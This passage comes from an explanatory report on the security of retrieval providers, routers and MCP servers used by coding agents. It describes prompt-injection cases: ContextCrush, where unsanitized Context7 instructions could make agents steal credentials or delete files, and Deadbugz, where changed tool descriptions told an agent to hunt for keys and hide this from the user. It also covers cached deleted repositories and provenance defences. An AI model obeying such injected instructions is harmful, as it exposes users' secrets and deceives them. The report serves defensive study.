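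In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested defences that run on the developer's side. Screening for unusual replies flagged 89% of plain injections but only about half of the evasive ones. It would be better if model companies signed their replies, so that the agent could check each command against what the model produced. The researchers found no major company that did this.

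These rates do not apply to retrieval providers, partly because routers from marketplaces and public lists are weak evidence about large, established companies. A router is also more dangerous than a page fetcher because it can rewrite a command after the model has chosen it, whereas a dishonest fetcher has to influence the model's choice with false text. But either can behave well during a short test and misbehave later.

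### ContextCrush

Upstash's Context7 service supplies coding agents with up-to-date software documentation. It had around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. In March 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in the service that it named ContextCrush.

The flaw was that Context7 delivered instructions from a feature called Custom AI Instructions to agents without sanitizing them. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* explains that when an agent made a routine request for documentation, an attacker could use these instructions to steal credentials from a developer's files or delete files.

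Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published three months earlier, described a model that scanned every code snippet for injections before storing it. The attack apparently used a field that this scan didn't cover. That field was also meant to contain instructions, so an agent had less reason to suspect them there than in the documentation itself.

Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck rated it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's detailed rating records no damage to Context7 but high potential damage to connected systems. An attacker needed only a low level of access. The advisory lists no fixed version, includes no reply from Upstash and mentions no victims.

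Upstash had warned users about such risks. Backslash Security, which also examined the service, quotes a Context7 disclaimer under which users proceed at their "own discretion and risk". Backslash considered the problem inherent in connecting agents to other people's data. It reports that Upstash responded by scoring how trustworthy sources are and planning to require people to sign up before adding them.

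### Pages that outlived their deletion

A provider can also harm the people who publish pages. In 2024 the security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could return the contents of one of Lasso's private software repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept a copy.

Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how its researchers measured the problem:

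1. They used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024.
2. They tried to open each one on GitHub. An error meant that the owner had deleted it or made it private.
3. They searched Bing for stored copies of the missing repositories.
4. They scanned the copies for passwords, access keys and the names of internal software packages.

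The recovered material came from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft itself. It contained more than 300 private keys and other secrets, and more than 100 internal package names. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for a company's software to download it.

Microsoft classified the issue as low severity and called the caching behaviour acceptable, but it removed Bing's links to cached pages and closed the site that stored the pages. According to a Lasso press release (2025), Microsoft received the report in November 2024 and made the change in January 2025, although the full account describes a fix within two weeks.

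The fix blocked people's access but not Copilot's. On 14 January 2025, Lasso's researchers read that Microsoft was suing a group over a tool for bypassing its AI safeguards, and that the tool's repository was no longer on GitHub. Copilot still gave the researchers the tool's code.

The count of 20,580 comes from Bing's cache, and Lasso tested Copilot on only a few examples, so it is unclear how much of this material Copilot would have returned. All of it had once been public, and other people may have copied it. But the owners could not withdraw it by changing their sites.

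### Tools that change after approval

Users normally approve a retrieval tool once and then use it many times. Anthropic points out that this works better for a program on the user's own computer, because the user can inspect the code and keep the same version. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time, so the original approval may no longer apply. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and try them with fake data first. It adds that an audit of a tool does not cover the data it returns.

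*Deadbugz* (Fogel, August 2026) describes an attack that depended on such a change. A remote server offered two harmless tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After three uses, the server changed the descriptions the agent reads to decide how to use the tools. The new text directed the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. Someone who tried the server twice with fake data would have found nothing wrong.

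The attacker sent 23 requests to add the server to other people's software projects, all within about 75 minutes. When Fogel's team checked, no project had accepted one through GitHub's normal process, and the report identifies no victims.

The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which Context7 also uses. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, for instance by rewriting a description while keeping the same name. The remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host.

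Most of these changes were probably innocent. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but the findings came from an automated scanner, and only 56% of those Kraishan checked by hand were real. The registry doesn't store the tool descriptions that agents read, so the census could not detect a change like the one in Deadbugz.

*MCP-38* (2026) notes that the software connecting agents to these servers does not alert users when a tool's description changes. Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of the description at approval and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. This check would have exposed Deadbugz, but it would help less with a retrieval provider, because the description "fetches a web page" can stay the same while the provider replaces its index, its sanitizer or its reading model. The text the provider returns is supposed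 to vary, so fingerprinting it cannot reveal whether a new result is wrong.

### What a shared provider does well

A large provider can detect attacks that any single user would probably miss. Suppose each agent that reads a hostile page has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the attack. On average, the first report comes from the hundredth agent. If 1,000 agents were due to read the page one after another, a provider that acted on the first report at once would protect about 900 of them.

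Upstash says it scans snippets before storing them in Context7 and reviews users' reports almost daily. It has updated or disabled hundreds of repositories because of those reports. It also lowers the reputation score of copied repositories. In its example, a copy of the documentation for Next.js, a popular web framework, had slightly more snippets than the original and the same quality score, so an agent could easily have chosen the copy. The copy's lower reputation score distinguished it from the original. Few individual developers would do this much checking, but Upstash gives no figures for how many attacks it misses.

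The same central position makes a failure more serious. One page the provider misses can reach every customer, as in the earlier snapshot calculation, and an outage can cut them all off. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Many servers in the registry are small community projects, so a large company's service would probably be more reliable. Even so, an agent that depends on a remote tool needs a plan for when that tool is unavailable.

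Ranking also gives a provider influence over which sources agents rely on. A provider that sells advertising or licenses content from certain publishers has a financial reason to favour those advertisers or publishers, and a user who receives three good sources cannot tell that a better one is missing. None of these studies tested for such favouritism.

Even a well-meant ranking can favour the wrong sources. Context7's reputation score depends partly on how many stars and followers an organisation has on GitHub. Kraishan found that stars were a weak guide to the security of MCP servers, and the same may be true of documentation. Library owners can also choose the questions that Context7 uses to calculate their library's quality score, so they can pick ones their documentation answers well.

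### Ways to check where a page came from

Several methods let an agent check a provider's work instead of taking it on trust.

With **signed web exchanges**, the council's server signs the page with its private key, and any cache can then deliver it. The agent's software can check the signature with very little computing and without contacting the council. But agents couldn't rely on this until most websites signed their pages. A signature can also remain valid for up to seven days, so a provider could still serve the old version after the council had corrected the page.

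**TLS transcript proofs** let a provider prove to others what a website sent, without the website's help. TLS doesn't normally allow this. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (TLSNotary, 2026) explains that the website and the visitor, here the provider, share the same secret key, so the visitor could use it to forge a page. TLSNotary, an open-source project, therefore adds a witness to the connection. The visitor and the witness each hold part of the key, so neither can forge the page alone.

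If the agent's own software is the witness, the agent does not have to trust the provider. But that software has to be online during the fetch, which is impossible if a crawler stored the page last week. Another organisation, called a notary, then has to act as witness and sign a statement that the agent can check later, and the agent must trust the notary. A developer can reduce this trust by requiring several notaries to agree. If each of three notaries had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 0.03%.

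The proofs are slow and use a lot of bandwidth. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a projected upload of 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. Fetching a 10 KB page with a 1 KB request would therefore take 25 + 10 + 0.4 = 35.4 MB. In tests with a 2 KB reply, TLSNotary (2026) measured 3.6 to 14.5 seconds, depending on the connection. A newer mode, in which the witness relays the encrypted traffic, took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. A cache could reduce the work per agent by making one proof for each stored copy and giving it to every agent.

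Much of the overhead comes from hiding private data from the witness, which is unnecessary for a council notice. For public data, TLSNotary recommends a method with less overhead that lets the witness read the page.

**Attested hardware** can show which program handled a page. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the program, and the agent compares it with the hash of code that someone has audited. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built this way, whose operator cannot read or change the traffic. Users have to trust 851 lines of its code, and it adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and which model company receives them.

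An enclave could also run a page fetcher and its text extractor, which would cover processing that a TLS transcript does not. This enclave would be harder to secure than the router because a fetcher has to be able to reach any website, while the router can send data only to destinations fixed in the audited program. If the enclave kept a cache, it would also need protection against an operator restoring an older set of stored pages.

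The hardware also has weaknesses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites an attack that requires $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes of physical access to the machine. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The payment service Peer still replaced TLS proofs with an enclave, which cut its checks from about thirty seconds to under one, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). TLSNotary comments that such methods "never remove trust; they relocate it", and would have preferred Peer to keep the proofs.

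In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested both TLS proofs and enclaves with AI agents. Requests with TLS proofs typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. The researchers thought an enclave was often enough for public data such as price feeds.

**Independent fetches** need no special cryptography. The developer gets the same page from a second provider and compares the two texts. Checking every page doubles the number of fetches and reveals the addresses to another company, so a developer might check only a random 1%. The chance of catching at least one of 300 altered pages is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%, but the chance of catching a single page altered for one user is only 1%. Zhang found that two ways of fetching a page often return different text even when neither provider has tampered with it, so there would also be many false alarms. The providers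 must also be independent of each other, and two assistants may use the same search index.

The methods would catch different problems:

| Problem | Signed exchange | TLS transcript | Attested fetcher | Independent fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alters the text | yes | yes | yes | if it compares that page |
| Provider serves an old copy | once the signature expires | if the proof is dated | if it prevents restoring old copies | if the page has changed |
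| Provider hides a source | no | no | if the enclave also runs the search | sometimes |
| Provider keeps the queries | no | no | if the enclave also handles the queries | no |
| Site shows only the crawler a hostile page | no | no | no | if the second fetcher looks different |
| Site shows everyone a hostile page | no | no | no | no |

The last row applies to the council page with the hidden block. The council's server sent the attacker's instructions, so a signature or transcript would correctly confirm that they came from the council. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside sources behave as they should, so their guarantee doesn't cover this attack. An agent that trusted a page more because its origin was verified could be easier to attack through a hacked site.

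Proof of origin can also interfere with removing an attack. If the provider sanitizes the page before delivering it, the text no longer matches the signature or transcript. The provider could instead deliver the original page with its proof and a list of passages to delete. Ordinary software on the agent's side could verify the original, make the deletions and pass only the result to the main model. The provider could still remove too much or too little, but it could not add text. A summary from a reading model can't be checked this way, because the model writes new text.
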